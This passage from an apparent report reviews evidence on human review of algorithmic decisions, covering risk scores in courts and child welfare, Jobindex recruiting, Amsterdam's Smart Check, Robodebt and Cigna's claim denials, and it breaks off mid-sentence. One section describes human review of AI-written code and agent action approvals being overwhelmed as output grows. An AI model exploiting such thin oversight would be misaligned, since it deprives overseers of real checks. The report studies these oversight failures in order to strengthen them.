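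In one version of Raji and Liu's model, a judge follows the assessment only if it has appeared in more than a certain share of previous cases. If that share is 60 per cent, researchers who show it in half the cases will find no effect, even though the judge would follow it every time after a full rollout. Raji and Liu also describe how a trial's design could affect the result if judges respond less after seeing too many high-risk warnings or too many of the algorithm's mistakes. Their evidence comes from mathematical models and a simulation, so it shows how a trial could give a misleading result but not that the Wisconsin trial did.

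A company can avoid the problem of partial exposure by assigning each manager to work either with the tool or without it, as Aka and colleagues did with recruiters. It then needs enough managers in each group for differences in their ability to average out.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that risk scores affected sentencing in Virginia, leading to longer sentences for defendants with higher scores and shorter ones for those with lower scores. However, judges were lenient toward young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The tool did not bring the gain in public safety that its designers had expected.

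Whether the leniency was a mistake depends on the purpose of sentencing. Youth may make someone more likely to reoffend, but many people also think it makes them less blameworthy. A judge who overrides the score for that reason may agree with its prediction but disagree about what to do. Similarly, if a tool recommends the applicant who will probably stay longest, and a manager instead hires someone with caring responsibilities who may need to leave sooner, she could be misreading the applicants or pursuing a goal that the tool doesn't account for. The firm has to decide whether it shares that goal before it can count her override as an error.

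The Kentucky overrides are harder to defend. A reform there set a default bail decision for each defendant based on a risk score, but judges could override it. Albright (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default with harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants, so their discretion widened the racial gap. To detect such a pattern, an auditor has to compare the groups separately on harsher and more lenient overrides. A simple count would miss a judge who overrode the default equally often for both groups, but was harsher to one and more lenient to the other.

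### Advisers who knew things the algorithm did not

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) looks for evidence that academic advisers at Georgia State University acted on facts missing from the data. It describes a student who told an adviser that a medical condition made it hard to walk long distances. The adviser arranged a timetable with classrooms close together, and the student got good grades. An algorithm using only the student's academic record could not have suggested this timetable.

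The advisers were part of a randomised trial. About half of 1,037 students received standard advice, while the others had specially trained advisers, regular reviews of their degree plans and an algorithm that warned of academic trouble. After four years, the second group had grades about 0.16 points higher on average, and more of them had graduated after six years. But the trial compared the whole package with ordinary advising, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the advisers' judgement. Georgia State was the only one of the 11 participating institutions to find significant benefits.

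Schechtman and colleagues therefore asked whether the advisers' actions contained information that was missing from the university's records. They paired students whose records were nearly identical at enrollment and randomly swapped their advice in the data. If the advisers had acted only on the records, and their advice had made no difference, the swapped advice should be about as strongly linked to the students' later results as the real advice. For five of the 20 types of advice, the real advice had a significantly stronger link.

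Two of these types of advice, including developing a degree plan, were associated with better results. The other three were associated with lower grades, but they may not have done harm, because a good adviser gives more help to students who are in trouble.

The five types made up 67 per cent of all the advice in the data, and the researchers estimate that two out of three interventions "plausibly" came from an expert using information the algorithm lacked. But this figure counts every piece of advice of those types, including any that was routine. Timetable advice was also linked to returning, but students who asked for help with next term's timetable were probably planning to return already, so the adviser may have had no effect on whether they did.

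The researchers count an action as expertly targeted only if it helps, the adviser chose it because of a fact unavailable to the algorithm, and that fact makes the action more helpful. They prove that records of actions and results alone can't establish that an action meets all three conditions. The advisers' notes mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances, which is good evidence that advisers used such information, but not that students did better as a result.

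### When to expect good overrides

Having information that an algorithm lacks doesn't guarantee good overrides. Managers in the 15 firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied could interview applicants, but those who departed most from the test's recommendations made worse hires. The paper cites psychological research in which interviewers were often overconfident about their ability to read candidates, so an interview can make a manager more confident without telling her much more about the applicant.

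The kind of information may matter more than the amount. A student's medical condition is a specific fact that someone else could check, and it clearly affects which timetable will work. A feeling that an applicant "would fit in" is hard to check and may reflect the manager's own preferences. The merchants' success with growing products fits this explanation if they knew about new demand that the sales records did not yet show. No one has tested the explanation directly, but an employer could ask managers who override the tool to name the fact it lacked, and later compare the results of overrides based on such facts with the results of other overrides.

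Letting people override an algorithm seems to do the most harm when the algorithm has plenty of relevant data and the person has only an impression, or a preference that the organisation would not defend in public. It is most promising for new or unusual cases, such as a product with little sales history. But a manager who overrides too often may believe that most of her cases are unusual, so it is better for the organisation to define in advance which cases qualify than to leave that to her. The car-parts retailer, for example, could define them by product stage.

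Most of these studies varied the tool, the information or the freedom to override. Few field experiments have varied a safeguard, such as a limit on exceptions, a second reviewer or a right of appeal, while keeping the tool the same. The Georgia State trial comes closest. It randomly assigned some students to specially trained advisers, but it provided the algorithm and the extra planning together.

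A large employer could run the missing experiment by capping exceptions for some managers and not others. It would need about 1,100 hires in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 6-point change in six-month retention, the gain that Hoffman and colleagues found from the test itself. It would need more if each manager's hires tend to resemble one another. Most firms don't hire that many people for one kind of job in a year, so they would have to pool results with other firms, as the test's supplier did for those 15 firms.

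## Records of human review in working systems

Few organisations can run a large experiment, but many have records of what their AI recommended and what staff then did. These records cover real decisions over months or years. However, nobody assigned the cases at random, so if reviewers get better results in some cases than in others, the cases themselves may be the reason.

### Recruiters at a Danish job portal

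*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) examines Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. For each vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contacts roughly 15 to 25 suitable people. The software hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender. Since 2023 it has also shown the recruiter 100 candidates chosen by an AI that compares the job advertisement with the CVs. The recruiter can skip this list, or consult it and then search for more people.

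The study covers 58,765 vacancies from April 2023 to July 2025. Recruiters consulted the AI's list for 37,070 of them and skipped it for 21,695. The researchers measured fairness by women's impact ratio relative to men, based on recruiters' contacts rather than hires. A ratio of 1.0 means parity. The researchers inferred gender from first names when candidates had not stated it. The trends were the same when they used only stated genders.

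| Who chose the candidates | Mean ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| The AI alone (its top candidates) | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who consulted the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – contacts they picked from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts they found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

The first row is hypothetical. It assumes that Jobindex automatically contacted the AI's top candidates for a vacancy, and that it contacted as many as the recruiter actually did.

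Recruiters contacted a more balanced group than the AI would have. The clearest evidence comes from the vacancies where recruiters consulted the list: the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.710, and the people recruiters picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791. Both figures come from the same vacancies, so differences between jobs are a less likely explanation for the gap. In the laboratory experiments, by contrast, people mostly failed to correct a biased AI.

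This is harder to explain, since the recruiters could not see anyone's gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters may have wanted a diverse shortlist, consciously or not. Recruiters may also have judged the CVs better than the AI did. The researchers suspect that the AI learned some of its imbalance from earlier years, when recruiters could see names and photos.

Kaya and Bogers also claim that people and AI together are "more than the sum of [their] parts", because recruiters searched more fairly after looking at the AI's list. The evidence for this is weaker. They report the difference between 0.854 and 0.813 as 0.063, but it is 0.041. They also report 0.063 as the difference between 0.876 and 0.813, where it is correct. Because of this error, it is unclear whether the significance level they give for the main comparison (p < 0.05) is right.

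A bigger problem is that recruiters chose when to consult the AI, often according to a vacancy's difficulty and industry. The AI produced a list for every vacancy, whether or not the recruiter looked at it. The published averages imply that its top candidates had a ratio of about 0.68 for the vacancies where recruiters skipped the list and 0.71 for the others. This gap of about 0.03 existed before any recruiter made a choice, so most of the 0.041 may come from differences between the vacancies.

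The ratio also compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, qualified or not. A value below 1.0 could just mean that Jobindex had more vacancies for electricians than for nurses. When the researchers compared contacts only with CVs in the same job category, men still had an advantage in about 85 per cent of the 87 categories. These included childcare, with a ratio of 0.73, although most childcare CVs belong to women. The researchers did not publish separate category figures for the AI and the recruiters, so readers cannot tell whether recruiters were fairer than the AI within each occupation.

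Jobindex knows how candidates responded but not whom the employers hired. Candidates were no less likely to respond positively when the recruiter had contacted a more balanced group. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, was the only one of the two researchers with access to the data.

### Hotline staff who saw wrong scores

The best records of how reviewers handle a faulty AI come from the child-welfare office of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its hotline staff decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, investigation is the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

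After the launch, a technical fault replaced some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. This accidentally created something like a set of seeded test cases. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen up to December 2017.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases that the tool marked for investigation by default, but only 57 per cent of those it had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the rest. When investigators visited these families, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. Investigators do not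 see the score, so this is good evidence that staff had found families who needed attention.

The staff had information that the faulty score lacked. They heard the caller, and they could open the original records, which still held the correct values. They had also learned to do the job without a score, an advantage that may fade as experienced people leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the scores more closely than senior workers who had made these decisions before the tool existed. Following a score closely is not a mistake in itself, but it leaves less protection when the score is wrong.

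De-Arteaga and colleagues could study only errors in which the software's score differed from what the formula should have produced, and most of the differences were small. Staff might do worse when the software works as designed but the formula misjudges a family, because the records would contain no discrepancy for them to notice.

### Overrides and the racial gap in Allegheny

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked whether staff made the tool's recommendations more or less equal. They compared the staff's decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then sent corrected data, and the researchers repeated their analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic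 Decisions"*. These are the corrected figures:

| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The original analysis had put the last two gaps at 9 and 20 points, so the main finding survived the correction. But the tool alone, which had looked 4.5 points more accurate than staff using it, was 2 points less accurate with the corrected data. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was better. They also question whether the comparison is fair, because the tool predicts events over the next two years, such as a child's removal from home, while staff had a different aim.

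The interviews help explain the smaller gap. In a blog post with the same title as the first paper, the research lab GroupLens (2022) describes a worker who disregarded a parent's ten-year-old prison record because it had no bearing on the child's present situation. If Black families have more such records, disregarding old ones will narrow the gap.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant to use the tool without people. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, this gap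 shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in how often children were removed from home within three months fell by about 1.7 points, or almost half.

Both findings can be true, because staff may have made the tool's recommendations less unequal while the tool made the staff's own decisions less unequal. But the findings suggest different lessons for an employer. Cheng and colleagues give a reason to let reviewers override freely, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest effects in high-risk cases, where the county had made overriding harder. The county's default is a compromise, because staff could still override it and did so in about a third of cases.

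The size of the tool's benefit is uncertain. Stapleton and colleagues found that the gap fell only slightly when the county introduced the tool, from 7.8 to 7.1 points. They counted children instead of reports and had data only from 2015, which may explain some of the difference. Other changes in the county could also have affected a before-and-after comparison. Rittenhouse and colleagues partly address this for removals by using a control group of abuse reports, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. Two of these three researchers helped write the 2017 report on the tool's development, so an independent replication would be valuable.

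The tool remained controversial. An Associated Press review, which the Pulitzer Center carried in 2022, raised concerns that tools of this kind were unreliable and could harden racial disparities. Stronger evidence of a benefit to children comes from a trial of a different tool by Grimon and Mills (2022), which Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. Grimon and Mills gave child-protection workers access to a risk score at random and found that access reduced hospitalisations for child injuries. Only 4 per cent of the children in that agency's system were Black, so the trial is less informative about racial gaps.

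### Review capacity as AI output grows

The reviewers at Jobindex and in Allegheny had time to look at other information. Finding that time becomes harder when an AI produces more work but the number of reviewers grows slowly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally checks before the company adopts it.

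The company reached its goal after ten months. Compared with early 2025, the number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to check.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

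For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 at the end. People reviewed more than before, commenting on about 65 compared with about 39, but the number that no colleague had looked at rose ninefold, from 11 to 99.

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Some of these approvals were probably rubber stamps, but others may have followed a careful reading that found nothing to fix.

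The decline in human review had no visible effect on quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but these measures can miss faults that cause no immediate trouble. The AI reviewers may also have been good enough, or the lost human reviews may never have caught many faults.

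Approval rates are no more informative. By the end of the period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, and the company was accepting about 85 per cent of all pull requests, compared with 91 per cent earlier. The high acceptance rate does not show continued confidence in the work, because the checks behind an approval had changed and, late in the period, the company had even begun to approve some pull requests automatically.

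Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time creates the same capacity problem. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, and it may ask for permission before some of them. If ten agents each make 30 requests an hour, a supervisor who does nothing else has 12 seconds for each request. He and colleagues advise companies to set targets for how much work is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside their output targets, and to decide in advance which work can go ahead without a person.

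This was one company with generous AI budgets, and code differs from most managerial decisions because developers can test code automatically and undo a bad change. An employer that rejects a good applicant may never find out, so a similar fall in human review could do more damage in hiring and leave even less trace in the records.

### Interpreting an override rate

Organisations often report how many recommendations their reviewers override, because their software already records it. In a yes/no decision, with the AI's error rate e, the detection rate h and the false override rate f defined earlier:

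override rate = h·e + f(1 − e)

The same override rate can therefore come from very different reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each handle the insurer's 10,000 claims, of which the AI gets 800 wrong, and each overrides 860 of them:

| Reviewer | Errors repaired | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of the errors | 720 | 140 | 220 |
| Catches 50% of the errors | 400 | 460 | 860 |
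| Overrides at random | 69 | 791 | 1,522 |

All three have an override rate of 8.6 per cent, but one removes almost three-quarters of the errors and another nearly doubles them. Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. If it falls to 2 per cent after a software update, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking its output.

The Allegheny records show how much extra information it takes to interpret an override rate. Staff overrode 34 per cent of the investigation defaults, which could reflect sound judgement or algorithm aversion. We know only because of the scoring fault that they overrode 43 per cent of the miscalculated defaults, and so did at least somewhat better than random. Unless more than about 40 per cent of all defaults were miscalculated, most of the overrides were of correctly calculated ones. Those overrides were not necessarily wrong, because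 a correctly calculated score is still only a prediction, and staff also had to consider what the caller said and whether someone had recently investigated the family. To judge overrides, an organisation needs a standard of correctness that does not come from the AI.

Anyone calculating an override rate also has to decide what counts as an override. Jobindex recruiters skipped the AI's list for 37 per cent of vacancies. One analyst might count each skipped list as 100 rejected recommendations, and another might leave those vacancies out because the recruiter never considered the AI's advice. Their rates would be very different.

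The insurer could tell its three reviewers apart by having someone recheck random samples of their overrides and accepted recommendations without knowing what the AI or the reviewer had decided. In 100 overrides, the rechecker would expect to find about 84 correct ones from the best reviewer, 47 from the middle one and 8 from the one who overrides at random. In 300 accepted recommendations, she would expect to find about 3, 13 and 24 missed errors, respectively. She needs both samples because a reviewer who overrides only the most obvious mistakes would do very well on the first while missing most of the errors. At three minutes per claim, rechecking these 400 decisions would take 20 hours for each reviewer.

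## Case reports of failed and effective safeguards

Few organisations publish records as detailed as those of Jobindex or Allegheny County. But when a safeguard fails badly enough, an inquiry, a court or a journalist may obtain internal documents and work out what the reviewers did. Three of the six cases here concern public bodies, which face much the same problem as a company that decides claims. Someone stopped the system in two of the cases.

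### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and its staff decide which claims to check and when to demand the money back. From 2013 they used a model that gave claims a risk score. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated non-Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. As a safeguard, a civil servant reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand. According to Amnesty, the reviewer received no information about why a claim had scored highly, so could hardly judge whether the suspicion was sound.

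Officials then often demanded the whole allowance back over a small mistake, such as a missing document, and for years the courts upheld this all-or-nothing reading of the law. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The demands put families into debt and some into poverty. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

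Parents' lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had pursued the matter for years. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority, so not all the harm can be attributed to the model. A fairer risk score would have changed which families officials checked, but a family with a missing document would still have had to repay everything.

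### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services decided whether people on welfare had been overpaid and how much they owed. From 2015 its Robodebt scheme relied on "income averaging", a fixed calculation that spread the yearly income in a person's tax records evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, so averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she truthfully reported no income. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the department used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

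Before the scheme, officers investigated such mismatches themselves and could ask employers for details. Robodebt removed this step for most cases and left recipients to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Recipients could also ask for a review and go to a tribunal. The commission described the automation as business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, the legal magazine LSJ reports.

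Appeals worked for some individuals but did not stop the Robodebt scheme. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunal members repeatedly rejected income averaging, yet the department kept using it until 2019. The Royal Commission also heard that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal.

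The Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people (AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*). Mothers told the royal commission about children who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

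APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, dates the heavy public criticism of the scheme to the end of 2016. The government did not stop raising debts based on averaging alone until November 2019, when a case reached the Federal Court. The royal commission began work in 2022 and reported in July 2023.

To prevent the false debts, an officer put back into the process would have needed the fortnightly payslips and permission to drop a debt when she could not get them. If she had applied the same averaging to the same tax data, she would have produced the same false debts.

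### Denied health claims at Cigna

Cigna, a US health insurer, decides whether to pay for tests and treatments that patients have already received. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks a claim against a fixed list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts the procedure. Cigna (2025) denies in court papers that PxDx is an "algorithm". The formal safeguard for patients is a doctor's review. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, and Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary.

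The two sides dispute what the doctors did. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, citing internal records, alleged that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. One had rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. At three minutes each, the 300,000 claims would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 47 doctors working full-time for those two months.

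Cigna calls the reporting biased and says it built PxDx to speed up payments. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), its lawyers say the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that medical directors looked at the procedure, diagnosis code and coverage policy before approving a denial. The patients suing Cigna took the figure from ProPublica, so their lawsuit does not independently confirm it.

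The economics make a careful review unlikely, however many seconds each one took. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list, and it later did. It expected to deny more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse and a doctor looking at the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. If so, the denials would save money only when the review cost much less than an ordinary one.

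Nobody has published an independent estimate of how many denials were wrong. Alan Muney, who helped create PxDx, said it merely let Cigna cheaply identify claims that it had a right to deny. Many of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies, but at least one was not. Cigna refused to pay $350 for Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D test, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no earlier record of a deficiency, although the test had found one. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unappealed.

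A federal judge let part of the lawsuit continue in March 2025. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, and on that basis he rejected Cigna's reading of its own plans, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". But he dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits, and found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not been used to review the claims of three of the six patients. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that by August 2026 two patients remained in the case and both sides were still gathering evidence. No court has decided whether the doctors really reviewed the claims.

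### Driver deactivations at Uber, and the Ola ruling

When Uber deactivates a driver's account, the driver loses their income from the app. Uber uses software to look for signs of fraud, and it said that specialist employees assessed the cases before it deactivated anyone. A lower court in Amsterdam accepted this claim in 2021.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case brought by drivers whom the company had accused of fraud. It found that Uber had not shown that human involvement in deactivating their accounts was much more than symbolic, so the deactivations came under the EU's limits on solely automated decisions. Uber had not explained its reviewers' qualifications or knowledge, and the drivers had been given no chance to speak to them. The practice came to light because drivers went to court with the help of a union and a data rights group.

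The ruling on Ola, another ride-hailing company, was mainly about access to data, including data on the scores Ola gave its drivers and its automated deductions from their pay, so it is weaker evidence about human review of deactivations.

Uber lost this point because it could not prove that its reviewers had done their work well. The ruling does not settle whether they had, or whether the drivers had committed fraud. A company with careful reviewers could lose in the same way if it keeps no record of who looked at a case, what they saw and why they agreed with the software.

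### Amazon's recruiting tool

Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in October 2018 that a team at Amazon had been working since 2014 on software to pick the best job applicants from their résumés. The experimental tool rated applicants from one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on résumés received over ten years, most of them from men.

People at Amazon checked the results of its tool for rating job applicants, but Reuters did not describe any formal safeguard, such as an outside audit. By 2015 they had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers made the tool neutral to these terms but could not rule out other forms of discrimination. Amazon disbanded the team developing it by early 2017.

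Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. So nobody outside the company knows whether any woman was turned down for a job because of it. The story came out only because five people who knew about the project spoke to Reuters anonymously.

Bias may not have been the only reason Amazon abandoned the tool. The tool also often recommended unqualified people, so Amazon lost little by dropping it. The case would be stronger evidence that bias checks are effective if the tool had otherwise worked well.

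### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare office decides which applications for benefits to investigate. An investigator can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home, so a needless investigation does harm even if she gets the money. Caseworkers used to choose the cases, and more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to choose the cases instead. It learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations and scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits.

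*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register, lists many safeguards. The city carried out privacy and human rights assessments and planned training against automation bias. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit.

The city also asked outsiders for advice. The consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved, but the Participation Council, 15 people who represent welfare recipients, did not. Its objections led the city to use fewer characteristics and to exclude age. In March 2022 the council argued that the experiment was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, and called for it to end, but the city continued.

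Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on about a year of recent applications. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, so the city could see which flags were wrong. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results. These are the figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
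|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, out of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears unfair to people without Dutch citizenship on the first three measures, but unfair to Dutch citizens on the last. When the groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation, no model can equalise all four measures unless it never flags anyone wrongly. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

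To correct the bias, the city retrained the model. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among the applications that had not, it did the reverse. This worked in testing, but not when the city used the model on live cases in mid-2023:

| Who chose the cases | Nationality | Gender |
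|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for Dutch nationals | More for women |
| First model, in testing | 30% more for non-Dutch citizens; almost twice as many for non-Western nationalities | 14% more for men |
| Corrected model, in testing | Almost equal | Gap against men remained |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | More for Dutch nationals | 22% more for women |

The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Smart Check was meant to reduce investigations but led to more of them, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Part of the problem was probably easy to fix. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people, so the model's cut-off was too low. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, but Lighthouse Reports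 gives no margins of error.

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm contained "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but admitted that the city could not rule out discrimination. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

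The human investigators helped to stop Smart Check without overriding it. The city discovered the bias by adding up the investigators' conclusions for each group, since no one could have seen it in a single file.

The public learned the details because the city gave journalists its code and documents and ran tests for them on data it could not legally share. Those tests showed that Smart Check also wrongly flagged parents more often, a problem the city had not checked for. The city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

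The process was still unfair after the city stopped the Smart Check pilot. The city went back to its caseworkers, although its own test had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at choosing cases, so anyone judging Smart Check by its paperwork would conclude that it had succeeded.

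### Comparing the safeguards

| Case | Time per decision | Authority to refuse | Evidence the reviewer had | Monitoring of outcomes | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare benefits | Not known | Limited by the all-or-nothing rule | A high score without reasons | None that stopped the harm | Courts upheld the rule for years |
| Robodebt | None for most debts | No reviewer in most cases | – | Officials ignored warnings | Corrected single debts |
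| Cigna (disputed) | 1.2 seconds | Yes, formally | Codes and policy, but not the patient's file | Number of cases cleared | Cigna expected 5% to use it |
| Uber | Not known | Claimed by Uber | Not shown | Not known | Drivers had no hearing |
| Amazon | Not known | Company could end the project | Résumés and ratings | Checks for gender bias | None known |
| Smart Check | Not known, but three employees | Yes, at each step | The application and further inquiries | Wrong flags by group | Not reported |

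Time per decision is the hardest feature to compare, because only the Cigna case has a figure and the company disputes it. More time would not have helped the Dutch civil servants much, because they could not see why a risk score was high.

A reviewer's formal authority doesn't explain why some safeguards failed and others worked, either. Cigna's doctors could in principle have refused to sign, but a doctor who opened every file would have fallen far behind on the monthly scorecard. In the two systems that were stopped, the important power was the authority to end the whole project, which belonged to people well above the reviewer.

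People could appeal in at least three of the four failures, but each successful appeal changed only one result. The Australian tribunals' decisions should have alerted the department that the calculation itself was wrong. Robodebt would probably have ended years earlier if someone with the power to stop it had been required to respond whenever several appeals succeeded for the same reason.

The clearest difference is in how organizations monitored outcomes. Amazon and Amsterdam both compared results between groups while their systems were still experimental, and acted on what they found.

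But money is another possible explanation. Amsterdam lost about half a million euros by stopping, and Amazon lost a tool that did not work well. The Australian government had hoped to save billions through Robodebt, and Muney believes that PxDx has saved Cigna billions. Good monitoring might not have stopped either system if the people who read the results also had to meet the savings target.

### Limits of case reports

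Six cases cannot show how often safeguards fail. Journalists and inquiries look for harm, and when a reviewer corrects a wrong denial, the only visible result is a paid claim. Reuters heard about Amazon's tool because insiders talked, and other companies may have abandoned similar tools without anyone outside finding out. Because the cases were selected this way, even a feature that all the failures share may not have caused them. If 80 per cent of all organisations rush their reviewers, we should expect about 80 per cent of scandals to involve rushed reviewers even if rushing makes no difference.

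The cases also have no comparison group. Nobody knows how many Dutch parents would have faced false accusations if officials had chosen the claims without a model, or how many of Cigna's denials a doctor with the full file would have upheld. Amsterdam came closest, because it had measured its caseworkers' errors before the pilot. But accounts differ on whether caseworkers also screened applications during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports says the model had fully replaced them, which would mean the city was comparing different applicants in different years.

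## Surveys and interviews on safeguards inside organisations

Surveys can show how common safeguards are, which inquiries and lawsuits can't, because most organisations never face either. Interviews add detail about how staff use AI from day to day. But both methods depend on people describing their own workplaces, and managers who believe they would notice a wrong recommendation have rarely measured how many they miss.

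### How common the tools and safeguards are

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of a manager's job. The survey asked about 15 tools, which instruct workers (by allocating shifts, for example), monitor them (by tracking how fast they work) or evaluate them (by setting targets or penalising poor performance). The full results appeared in 2025 in the OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace*.

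The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a shorter brief on the same survey, gives these shares of managers whose firms provided the tools:

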